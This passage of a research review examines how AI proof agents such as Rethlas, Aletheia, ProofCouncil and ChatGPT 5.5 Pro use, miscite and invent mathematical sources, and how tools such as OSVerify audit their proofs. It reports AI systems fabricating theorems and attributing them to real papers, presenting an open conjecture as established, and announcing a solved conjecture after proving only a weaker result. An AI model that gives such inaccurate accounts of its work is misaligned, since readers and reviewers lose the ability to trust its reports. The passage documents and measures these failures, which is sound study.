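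Agents that find their own sources can rely on unpublished work. When An and colleagues removed the separate citation check from QED, one attempt used a theorem that appeared only in research notes.

### Why the results disagree

The tests on integer sequences and olympiad problems may have been too small to detect a benefit. Small samples don't explain the result from Arnal and colleagues, whose paired comparison is consistent with at most a small average gain.

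Poor search could also have hidden a benefit on the integer sequences, but Arnal and colleagues gave their agents the right passage. The supplied-source test showed that finding the right source isn't always enough in ordinary-language proofs either. *Re²Math* treats choosing a source and extracting a usable result from it as separate abilities.

The kind of problem probably matters. Textbook exercises often use a theorem or technique from the same chapter, and Yang and colleagues had marked a helpful passage for every exercise. Many conjectures about integer sequences have no such passage in the literature. But this can't be the whole explanation, because every problem in *AutoformBench* came with a relevant passage and the models still gained little.

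What the models already know is a more promising explanation. Models from 2026 may no longer need a standard textbook that helped o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Two studies of newer mathematics fit this idea:

- *GenLimitLib* (2026) describes a formal library for a specialised area of learning theory. Agents produced valid proofs in 79 of 100 attempts with the library and 48 of 100 without it. On one theorem closely related to the library's contents, they went from 0 of 20 to 20 of 20.
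- In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a model had generated 2,123 theorems. It could prove 99% of them again with the earlier theorems in its prompt, but only 91% with just the definitions.

But a formal library also saves work, because an agent can use its lemmas without proving them again. We therefore can't tell how much of these gains came from new knowledge. Search within Lean's existing library also has mixed effects. Removing the search changed the number of theorems proved by at most two in *VERITAS* (2026), while better retrieval led to more finished proofs in *LeanSearch v2*.

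Feedback is another possible explanation. The agents in the two large Lean experiments could test a proof, read the error and try again, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had no proof checker. A hint that helps a first attempt succeed may add little for an agent that can find the same idea after dozens of failed attempts. The models and the feedback both differed between the 2025 and 2026 experiments, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

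### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would use proof gaps from papers that appeared after the model's training cutoff, and block access to those papers. It would include some steps that need a published theorem and some that don't. Before the test, the researchers would check whether the model could state each required theorem from memory.

The same model would then attempt every gap on the same budget in five conditions: with no literature, with ordinary search, with the right theorem's statement, with the statement and its proof, and with a similar theorem that doesn't fit. Different results would point to different explanations:

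- If the right statement helps but search doesn't, the search is failing to find it.
- If the statement helps only when the model couldn't recall the theorem, the benefit comes from missing knowledge.
- If adding the proof helps further, the model is learning a technique as well as a fact.
- If the unsuitable theorem lowers the score, the model has trouble judging whether a theorem applies.

Repeating the test with and without feedback from a proof checker would show whether feedback makes the literature less useful. The normal work of research agents doesn't provide a comparison between having the literature and not having it. Rethlas, for example, alternates between working with and without search, so we can't tell from its finished proofs what it would have achieved without any search.

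The test would need more problems than most of these studies used. If access to the literature changed the outcome on 15% of gaps and raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 470 gaps for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

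## Reports from agents at work on research problems

Agents working on open problems have found theorems in distant parts of the literature and applied them correctly. They have also cited theorems that don't exist, and real theorems that are too weak for the argument. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports expert reviews of 39 solutions that four AI systems wrote for unpublished research problems. The reviewers found wrong citations in at least 13 of the solutions.

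Most other reports describe individual successes, often in the words of the people who built the agent. These reports are good evidence of what an agent can do, but not of how often it succeeds.

### How Rethlas works

Rethlas, whose developers are mostly at Peking University, writes proofs in ordinary language. Its generator writes a series of lemmas with proofs, ending with the theorem. Its verifier checks the proof and returns a list of critical errors and gaps, with hints for repairing them. The two repeat this until the verifier finds no errors or gaps.

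The generator keeps its notes from one round to the next, including a record of failed approaches. The verifier starts afresh each round and, as in QED, receives none of the reasoning behind the proof. Liu, one of the developers, compares this to journal refereeing, since models, like authors, tend to accept their own proofs.

As in QED, the proof must give the full statement and source of every result it takes from the literature, so that the verifier can check it. The verifier is instructed to look up the source's definitions too, because the same word can mean different things in two papers.

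Rethlas allows searching only in even-numbered rounds, so that the agent alternates between working on its own and reading. The agent has instructions to read the proofs of promising theorems as well as their statements, in case a technique is useful.

### Anderson's question about local rings

The most thoroughly checked result from Rethlas answers a question D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 about *local rings*, which are number systems with a built-in notion of closeness. In the ring of power series in x, for example, two series are close if they agree up to a high power of x. An *ideal* is a set of elements closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring, such as the set of all multiples of x.

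A ring is *quasi-complete* if every infinite decreasing sequence of its ideals gets arbitrarily close to its intersection. It is *weakly quasi-complete* if this holds for every such sequence whose intersection contains only 0. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

Anderson had proved that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. (A quotient is what remains after setting some elements of the ring equal to 0.) Rethlas therefore needed a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

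*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that the agent searched the theorem search engine Matlas for its guess that some weakly quasi-complete ring has a particular bad quotient. The search led it to research on how a local ring relates to its *completion*, a larger ring that fills in missing limits as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Two of the agent's three plans then failed, but while working on them it found a 2006 theorem by David Jensen that suggested a fourth.

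Jensen's theorem describes which complete rings T are the completion of a ring A with two properties: elements of A factor into primes in only one way, and every nonzero prime ideal of T contains a nonzero element of A. By a theorem of Jonathan Farley, the second property makes A weakly quasi-complete.

Rethlas took T to be the ring of power series in x, y and z with complex coefficients, subject to x² = yz. Factorisation in T isn't unique, because x·x and y·z are different factorisations of the same element. The agent used this to find a prime element of A that is not prime in T. By another of Anderson's theorems, the quotient of A by that element isn't weakly quasi-complete, so the answer to the question is no.

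The proof checks every hypothesis of Jensen's theorem, including that T has the same number of elements as its field of coefficients. This is true for complex coefficients but would be false for rational ones, since there are only countably many rational numbers and uncountably many infinite lists of them.

The mathematician Shiji Lyu checked the proof. A second agent, Archon, then translated it into Lean, along with key results from six of the papers it relies on, so the Lean check covers those results as well as the new argument. The translation took about 19,000 lines and 80 hours.

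*On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the proof with a small mistake about a supposedly known fact. The paper justifies the condition on the size of T by stating that there are exactly as many power series over any uncountable field as there are elements in the field. This is true for the complex numbers, so the proof is still correct, but it is false for some larger fields. If a field has ℵ_ω elements (the smallest infinite size with infinitely many infinite sizes below it), there are more power series over it than elements in it. An agent that reused the claim for such a field would misapply Jensen's theorem.

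### Other results, and who checked them

Jiang and colleagues present Rethlas's answers to eight problems, including Anderson's. Two of the others concern whether certain properties of a ring carry over to a larger ring built from it and a group. Because one of the properties implies the other, Rethlas could answer both with a single counterexample, which it based on a known example by Sarah Glaz.

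Jiang and colleagues write that human experts verified all eight proofs, but they name only Lyu, who checked the proof for Anderson's problem. Four of the paper's six authors also co-wrote the technical report on Rethlas.

In another project, mathematicians gave Rethlas a conjecture about certain objects of rank r on a curve of genus g, which they expected to hold when g is much larger than r. The agent proved it for g ≥ r² + 1 and found that one assumption was unnecessary. It also used a result by Aaron Landesman and Daniel Litt from a distant topic to show that the conjecture can fail without a condition of this kind. Jiahong Yu, who had suggested the problem, evaluated the output.

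Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, started from a counterexample that Rethlas had found in just under five hours. The agent had to decide whether the roots of certain polynomials are always real and negative, and it found a case in which they aren't. It didn't notice that its construction could also settle a weaker conjecture about the coefficients. Cheng and Liu generalised the construction and obtained the polynomial

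1 + 652t + 651t² + 1395t³ + 651t⁴ + 63t⁵ + t⁶.

Both conjectures imply that the coefficients rise to a single peak and then fall. Here they drop from 652 to 651 and then rise to 1395, so both conjectures are false. Cheng and Liu proved their general theorem in two ways, which makes this result easier to trust than a counterexample alone from an agent.

### The cocharacter citation error

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, suggested a question about *algebraic groups*, which are groups defined by polynomial equations. Many consist of matrices. A *cocharacter* maps the nonzero numbers into such a group while preserving multiplication. For example, one cocharacter sends each number t to the diagonal matrix with entries t and 1, and another sends it to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and t.

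Two cocharacters λ and μ are *conjugate* if some element g of the group satisfies gλ(t)g⁻¹ = μ(t) for every t. The two in the example are conjugate, because g can be the matrix that swaps the coordinates. Conrad asked whether cocharacters that become conjugate over a larger field must already be conjugate over the original one. These two are, because the swap matrix contains only 0s and 1s, which belong to every field.

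GPT-5.5 Pro by itself gave a wrong proof. Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, proved in 44 minutes that the answer is always yes for connected smooth groups of this kind. The proof compares two finite sets of vectors called *roots*, which describe the group over the original field and over a larger one. It depends on the fact that a basis for the second set restricts to a basis for the first, possibly with 0 added.

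That fact is in Theorem C.2.15 of *Pseudo-reductive Groups*, a copyrighted book by Conrad, Ofer Gabber and Gopal Prasad. According to Liu, the agent didn't cite the book because the rule about full quotation would have required it to reproduce the book's text. The agent searched the web for the theorem's number, found a survey by Conrad and Prasad on Conrad's website, and cited Theorem 5.3.2(iv) of the survey instead.

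The survey's proof of that theorem refers back to Theorem C.2.15. But the survey's theorem omits the part of the result that Rethlas needed. The theorem that the agent proved and the fact it used are both correct, but the verifier accepted a step that the citation doesn't support.

If the agent quoted the survey accurately, the theorem it cited didn't justify the proof step. If it added the missing fact to the survey's theorem, it also misquoted the survey. Either way, carefully comparing the survey, the quotation and the proof step would have exposed the error.

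The rule was meant to stop the agent from citing theorems it couldn't produce, but it ruled out a suitable theorem that the agent couldn't quote and allowed an unsuitable one that it could. Lyu and colleagues also accept a faithful restatement as grounding. A mathematician would have written "see Theorem C.2.15" and restated the needed part.

The technical report, which Liu co-authored, gives a somewhat different explanation: the agent tried to download the book and failed. If so, relaxing the rule would have let the agent cite a theorem it hadn't read, which the rule is meant to prevent. Better access to the literature would have helped more. When Archon needed papers behind a paywall, a person downloaded them and put them in its reference folder.

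Under either explanation, the agent should have named the book, marked the citation as unchecked and left it for a person to confirm. A rule that accepts only fully quoted results would reject such a citation, which gives the agent a reason to look for a substitute.

Conrad verified the output. He was unusually well placed to do so because he had co-written both the book and the survey. Another referee might have followed the reference to the survey, seen that its proof leads to the right theorem, and accepted the citation.

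### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Feng and colleagues found that training the model to use search led it, in many cases, to cite a real paper that lacked the claimed result instead of inventing a paper. Aletheia's largest trial on open problems also showed that an agent can misunderstand a question or work on one that someone has already answered.

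The trial used 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's online database. A model screened the answers first, then human experts examined the promising ones and could clearly grade 200. Feng and colleagues report that 137 of these (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

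The other 50 correct answers relied on a reading that missed the point of the problem, often one that made it trivial. This resembles an error of sufficiency, because the proof is valid but doesn't establish what the reader needs.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that eight of the 13 useful answers concerned problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, although Liu credits Aletheia with four. Either count is less than 1% of the 700 problems.

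An agent completing a proof succeeds if it finds an existing solution, because the reader can then check the source. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems database hadn't marked as solved, and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. The database's "open" label therefore sometimes meant only that nobody had found the published solution. At the end of October 2025, 685 of its 1,105 problems had that label.

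When an agent solves a problem that has already been solved, people may mistake the result for new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and an AI system called Aristotle translated them into Lean. One of these, Problem 397, later turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean couldn't have revealed this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

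Problem 728 has fared better so far. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found "as of the date of this writing". An earlier solution that nobody has found could still exist.

### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians set problems from their own research before publishing the proofs. An agent therefore can't look up the answer in the paper, as several models seem to have done in *Re²Math*.

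In the first round, eleven mathematicians released ten problems. According to Liu, expert reviewers judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia. But *First Proof* (2026) had no formal grading scheme, and the organisers didn't check how much help the systems had received. OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems involved human supervision.

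The round illustrates how hard a bad proof can be to spot, though it provides little evidence about citations. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's submissions for Problem 7, one valid and the other with a well-hidden fatal error. A model checking the invalid proof was likely to object instead that it treated every group of a certain type as a group of matrices. That isn't true in general, but mathematicians working on such problems conventionally assume it.

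### First Proof, June 2026

The second round was much stricter. The organisers ran every system themselves, without human help, and removed the systems' names from the solutions. Two or three experts then reviewed each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both used GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI entered the same model with a single prompt that asked for complete proofs or careful citations throughout. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical faults during the test. The table shows the editors' decisions and the citation problems that the reviewers flagged. The citation counts are minimums, and a solution can appear in both columns.

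| System | Passed | Wrong citation | Missing citation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 2 | 4 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | 2 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 7 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | 2 | 3 | $1,014 |

The two larger systems had fewer wrong citations than the model they were built on, which suggests that repeated checking helps. But the checking was expensive, and Abouzaid and colleagues note many citation failures even though the harnesses tried to check their references.

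Three of the 13 solutions with wrong citations passed, compared with 14 of the other 26. The rules didn't allow reviewers to fail a correct proof for bad references, so wrong citations alone can't explain this difference. The reviewers' comments suggest another reason, which is that the systems often worked out routine steps in great detail, then gave only a citation or a phrase such as "standard arguments" for the hardest step.

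The clearest case comes from a problem by Larry Guth about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such statement. One reviewer wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

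Another problem involves coins with non-negative weights that add up to 1, each landing heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The value p = 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, at least two coins must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

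ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA Moonshot both argued that every p up to 1/3 works. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published sources, but the reviewers couldn't find the lemmas there. They constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. A slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's would be a version of an open conjecture, so the model had presented an unproved statement as a known result.

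ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem passed, but the agent missed a useful theorem. It reduced the problem to a question about colourings, which is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in slightly different terms. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n ≥ 4k, then at least a certain number of groups of k of them also have non-negative sums. Alexey Pokrovskiy has proved a weak form of it, which settles the coin problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil didn't recognise the conjecture, so it didn't find this result, and its own argument covered only certain fractions, such as p = 1/k.

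ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake when asked whether a random process has at most one *invariant distribution*, a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. The model cited a real result but claimed that it holds from every starting point, when it holds only from almost every one. Any exceptions have probability 0 under a given invariant distribution, but a second invariant distribution could be concentrated entirely on them, so the result doesn't rule out a second one. The reviewers noted that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

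ProofCouncil solved that problem with Khoa Lê's published stochastic sewing lemma. The human authors had also used the lemma, but ProofCouncil applied it differently and obtained a stronger intermediate result. All three reviewers rated the solution essentially flawless.

On a problem about matroids, ProofCouncil cited two sources for a claim that isn't in the literature. One proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The reviewers thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

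Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about folding a strip into a Möbius band, closely related to a theorem Schwartz had already published. Momus applied the theorem directly, but the theorem covers only maps that preserve lengths, and the maps in this problem change them. The other three systems adapted Schwartz's proof to the new maps and passed.

Two of those three didn't cite Schwartz's paper, although they reused its labels, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the solution. The reviewers made similar complaints about a logic problem, where two correct solutions used Daniel Turetsky's published ideas without mentioning him. Such proofs are mathematically sound, but journals could reject them because they don't show where their ideas came from.

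Mohammed Abouzaid and Lauren Williams, two of the organisers, discussed the results with Scientific American. The magazine's report, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), describes the models as particularly good at finding obscure references. This is compatible with the wrong citations, because a system can search well and still invent a source when nothing in the literature fits.

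Scores rose in the next round, which used ten new problems and whose results were released in October. ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Both had web search. Of the other three systems, MerLean solved four, Siege solved three and declined to answer five, and Humanize solved none. The problems differ from those in June, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better use of the literature.

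### Selected problems and unreported failures

Developers choose which successes to publish and rarely say how many problems their agent tried. For example, the public list of Rethlas's results is a growing collection of solved problems, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

Liu reports one set of failures. Rethlas made three attempts at a problem about matroids, and its verifier rejected every draft. According to the logs, the agent had confused related concepts, such as the versions of a theory with whole-number and fractional coefficients. Danus, a later system that runs several Rethlas-style agents in parallel, solved the problem in about five days. The failed attempts took time but didn't produce a false theorem. More reports of this kind would help readers judge how often the verifier catches a mistake.

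Comparisons with other models have a similar weakness. Liu compares Rethlas with GPT-5.5 Pro in its web interface on the cocharacter question, but one result from each is too few to distinguish the effect of the design from luck.

Developers also grade their own systems in ways that can overlook bad citations. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a test of its system, Ansatz, on the October problems. A second language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers but didn't review the proofs, so a solution with the right answer and an invented theorem could receive full marks.

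First Proof avoids most of these problems, but its questions aren't typical proof gaps either. The organisers wanted problems that the literature doesn't already solve, so before the June round they dropped one candidate that a model immediately reduced to a known result and another whose answer followed quickly from a paper that a model's search found. The test is therefore a good measure of original work, but it leaves out the cases in which a citation is most useful. Wrong citations may be less common when a suitable theorem exists and the agent only has to find it.

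## Audits of finished proofs and of the sources they cite

A wrong citation can remain in the finished proof, as it did when Rethlas's built-in verifier accepted a survey that didn't support the step. An AI review, a referee or a later reader may catch it. AI reviews have found mistakes in finished proofs, including some that experts had missed. But published audits rarely list the individual mistakes, so they are little evidence of how often a review catches a bad citation.

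A review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a proof is correct. In one case, twelve AI reviews of the same draft missed an error that a different kind of review found. The cited sources can be wrong too. A search for counterexamples found a major error in about 6% of the mathematics papers it covered, and an agent that quotes such a paper accurately may copy the error into its own proof.

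### How OSVerify looks for errors

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that filters proofs before experts read them. It separates suspecting an error from confirming it, two jobs that a reviewer normally does together. Nie and colleagues expect confirming an error to be easier than finding one, because it requires checking a single objection rather than searching the whole proof.

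The *proposer* reads the whole proof, splits it into two consecutive parts, and splits each part in two again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces to examine. For each piece, it lists possible errors and explains why each might invalidate the proof. It keeps the full proof in view while examining each piece, so it can see a definition given several pages earlier.

The *validator* then receives one proposed error at a time, together with the problem and the full proof. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error, and the proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. For example, a proof whose three proposed errors receive 0, 3 and 15 such votes scores 15 out of 16. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

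Nie and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In one, a single judge reads the whole proof and accepts or rejects it. In the other, the judge does this 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts are rejections.

### How many invalid proofs it rejects

Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because valid proofs of hard problems are rare. If only one proof in 100 were valid, a system that rejected everything would be 99% accurate but would miss the valid proof. Nie and colleagues instead measure the share of invalid proofs that a system rejects while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

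The evaluation used three benchmarks. Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American university contest. Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions to difficult competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to the first 20 First Proof problems. The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected under the 5% limit.

| Base model | Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
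|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini | Single judge | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 16 votes | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| gpt-5-mini | OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A score of 0% means that the single judge rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof.

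If 100 of 1,000 proofs were valid and the rates for gpt-oss-120b on FirstProof-Eval applied, voting and OSVerify would each accept 95 of the valid proofs. Voting would also accept 577 invalid ones, compared with 378 for OSVerify, so an expert would have to read 672 proofs after voting and 473 after OSVerify.

OSVerify makes many more model calls than a single judge, but its lead over voting isn't due to extra computation. When both used gpt-oss-120b and about 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the invalid proofs, compared with 41.4% for voting.

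Nie and colleagues chose weak base models because the test was meant to imitate research problems too hard for the reviewing model, and the newest models might have solved the test problems themselves. The scores therefore compare the three methods and don't show how well current models review proofs.

The benchmarks are also small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection, and a single disputed label could change the scores noticeably. Nie and colleagues also set each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the result, which favours any method with an adjustable threshold. When they repeated the Putnam test with thresholds set on 100 other valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and two of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no proofs.

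A system could also score well on Putnam100 partly by recognising style, because all the valid proofs are official solutions and all the invalid ones come from language models. The trained validator may have learned to do this, since its training data included other Putnam solutions. Training brought no improvement on Hard2Verify, which contains only model-written solutions. Nie and colleagues instead explain the lack of improvement by saying that the untrained validator had already confirmed nearly all the errors the proposer could find.

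### Whether it would catch a bad citation

OSVerify's instructions cover some citation errors. They tell the proposer to report any theorem that the proof uses without its hypotheses, and any important step that cites a theorem without verifying that the theorem's hypotheses hold. But they tell it not to object when a proof cites a well-known theorem without proving it.

On FirstProof-Eval, the validator follows a more lenient rule because experts accept proof sketches there. It can reject a proof for using a theorem that doesn't apply, but a missing explanation justifies rejection only if the validator can show that the step fails. A proof that applied dominated convergence without mentioning the bounding function could pass if no one found a counterexample like the tall, thin rectangles.

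The published prompts contain the problem and the proof but not the cited sources. The validator can therefore judge whether a quoted theorem is true and fits the step, but not whether the cited book contains it. It could recognise a false invented theorem, but it would have trouble spotting a true theorem attributed to the wrong paper. The verifier in QED, by comparison, opens each cited link and looks for the statement.

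Human reviewers also miss invented theorems. The mathematicians who labelled Hard2Verify had marked 42 of its 200 solutions as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined those 42 and found five invalid, which a human expert confirmed. One of the five relied on a nonexistent theorem to get a probability of 1/2, when the correct answer was about 1/3. The errors in the other four were circular reasoning, a false lemma, an upper bound treated as an equality, and the omission of half the proof.

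### Eleven OpenAI preprints

OSVerify's developers switched to stronger models for research papers. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI, and that human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions remained valid after revision. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, says that the preprints were about central problems such as the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, and that OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes.

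Mistakes in all eleven papers suggest that such errors are common in AI-written mathematics. But neither account describes each mistake, so we can't tell whether any involved a misquoted theorem or an unmet hypothesis. The accounts also don't give the number of false alarms, which determines how much work the experts had to do to confirm the real errors.

In another case Liu describes, Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis coincide. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed the draft, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error, which broke the repaired proof. Liu doesn't say whether either error involved a citation.

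Authors can also get useful results from an ordinary chatbot. Before posting *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026), its author asked ChatGPT to review a proof. ChatGPT found a gap where the argument passed from infinitely many coordinates to finitely many, and suggested a repair, which the author checked and used.

### The Manin constant draft

An elliptic curve is a curve such as y² = x³ − x. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a map onto it from a *modular curve*. The map lets us compare two natural ways of measuring along the elliptic curve, and the ratio between them is the *Manin constant*. Yuri Manin conjectured around 1970 that the constant is always 1 or −1 for a standard choice of curve and map. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove this conjecture in *On The Manin Constant*.

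ChatGPT-6 Pro found the first proof, after many prompts and some false starts. In an early attempt, the agents announced that they had solved the conjecture. A person compared their result with the conjecture and found that it was too weak, because the agents had proved only that the constant divides the degree of the map.

After other agents had produced a cleaner proof, Chi ran twelve checks on it with Codex running GPT-6 Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and it found one. The mistake was a claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the *p-adic numbers*, which extend the rational numbers in a different way from the real numbers. The claim presumably fails because the equation of such a curve can have coefficients that aren't rational. The mistake affected three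 places, and OSVerify suggested a repair. A further check with OSVerify running GPT-6 Astra found nothing else.

The false claim originated in the draft, so this was not a citation error. But it resembles the domain errors in the worked cases, where a model applied a true statement about one kind of object to another kind.

Twelve clean reviews by the same few models are weaker evidence than they sound, because the reviews aren't independent. If a claim looks plausible to a model once, it will probably look plausible the next time. If each review had an independent 20% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance of all twelve missing it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. Without independence, the chance is probably higher. The voting results are consistent with this. With gpt-oss-120b, raising the number of verdicts from 16 to 64 didn't increase the share of invalid proofs rejected on either Putnam100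 or FirstProof-Eval under the 5% limit.

The case is weaker evidence that OSVerify's design explains the result. A stronger model can't be the explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol is older than GPT-6 Astra. But Chi and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on its own. The case also involves only one error in one draft, and the people who described it include a developer of OSVerify.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

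On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. According to Liu, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, have computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without such code (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

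OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A reviewer who checked only that those two papers described the construction faithfully would have missed the error.

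OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. It doesn't specify how many revisions concerned hypotheses, or whether those were hypotheses of cited theorems.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but this isn't an error rate, because few people could have read many of the manuscripts closely in that time. Liu gives the same reference for the 722 manuscripts and for the eleven preprints that OSVerify reviewed, so the eleven are probably part of this collection. If they are, OSVerify's closer review found mistakes in all eleven, and the early corrections greatly understate how many of the 722 contain errors.

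*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on an OpenAI manuscript that came with a Lean proof. The paper relies on the Lean proof instead of the manuscript's text, and its author also checked the cited results against their sources. More than half of the results in the collection have no computer-checkable proof, so it would be harder to decide whether to trust them.

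### Sources that a proof leaves out

Reviewers who check only for mathematical errors won't notice missing credit. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* criticises an OpenAI paper for presenting an idea as its first innovation, although the idea was already prominent in a 2016 paper that the OpenAI paper doesn't cite. The idea was to apply the Mellin transform, a standard integral transform, to a class of functions named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. An expert noticed the omission because they knew the earlier work.

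Codex reviewed the literature and identified a 2026 paper by Hongbo Yin as the closest earlier use of the main method in Chi and colleagues' proof. Two of Chi's team separately examined the agents' search histories and found no sign that the agents had looked up or read Yin's paper before finding the proof.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a search history can't rule out that the model had learned the idea in training. They add that another mathematician first asked Codex about Yin's paper and then got most of the proof from a single short prompt. They therefore credit Yin with the idea, whether or not the model took it from the paper. The logs made it possible to check part of where the idea came from, but someone still had to look for the closest earlier work in order to cite it.

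### False theorems in the literature

A faithfully quoted theorem can still be false. For every whole number n greater than 1, there is a prime strictly between n and 2n. If a paper left out "greater than 1", its theorem would be false, because no prime lies strictly between 1 and 2. An agent that applied the paper's version to n = 1 would quote its source accurately and satisfy every stated hypothesis, but reach a false conclusion.

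In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a search for such errors. Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics, asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded by severity. The table shows the share of papers in each category.

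| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Most of the earlier papers therefore had a main theorem that was false as written, although the fault was usually easy to fix. A human reader may silently correct a missing "greater than 1", but an agent instructed to quote sources word for word would keep the error.

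Gehrunger suggests that later papers may have improved because some authors checked their drafts with AI and corrected what it found. Another possible reason is that more of the later papers contain AI-written arguments, whose errors could be harder for a model to detect, in which case part of the improvement isn't real. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI.

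The fall in major errors is also uncertain because only two of the 137 later papers had one. The true rate for later papers could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.2%, compared with 4.4% to 8.0% for the earlier papers. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be due to chance.

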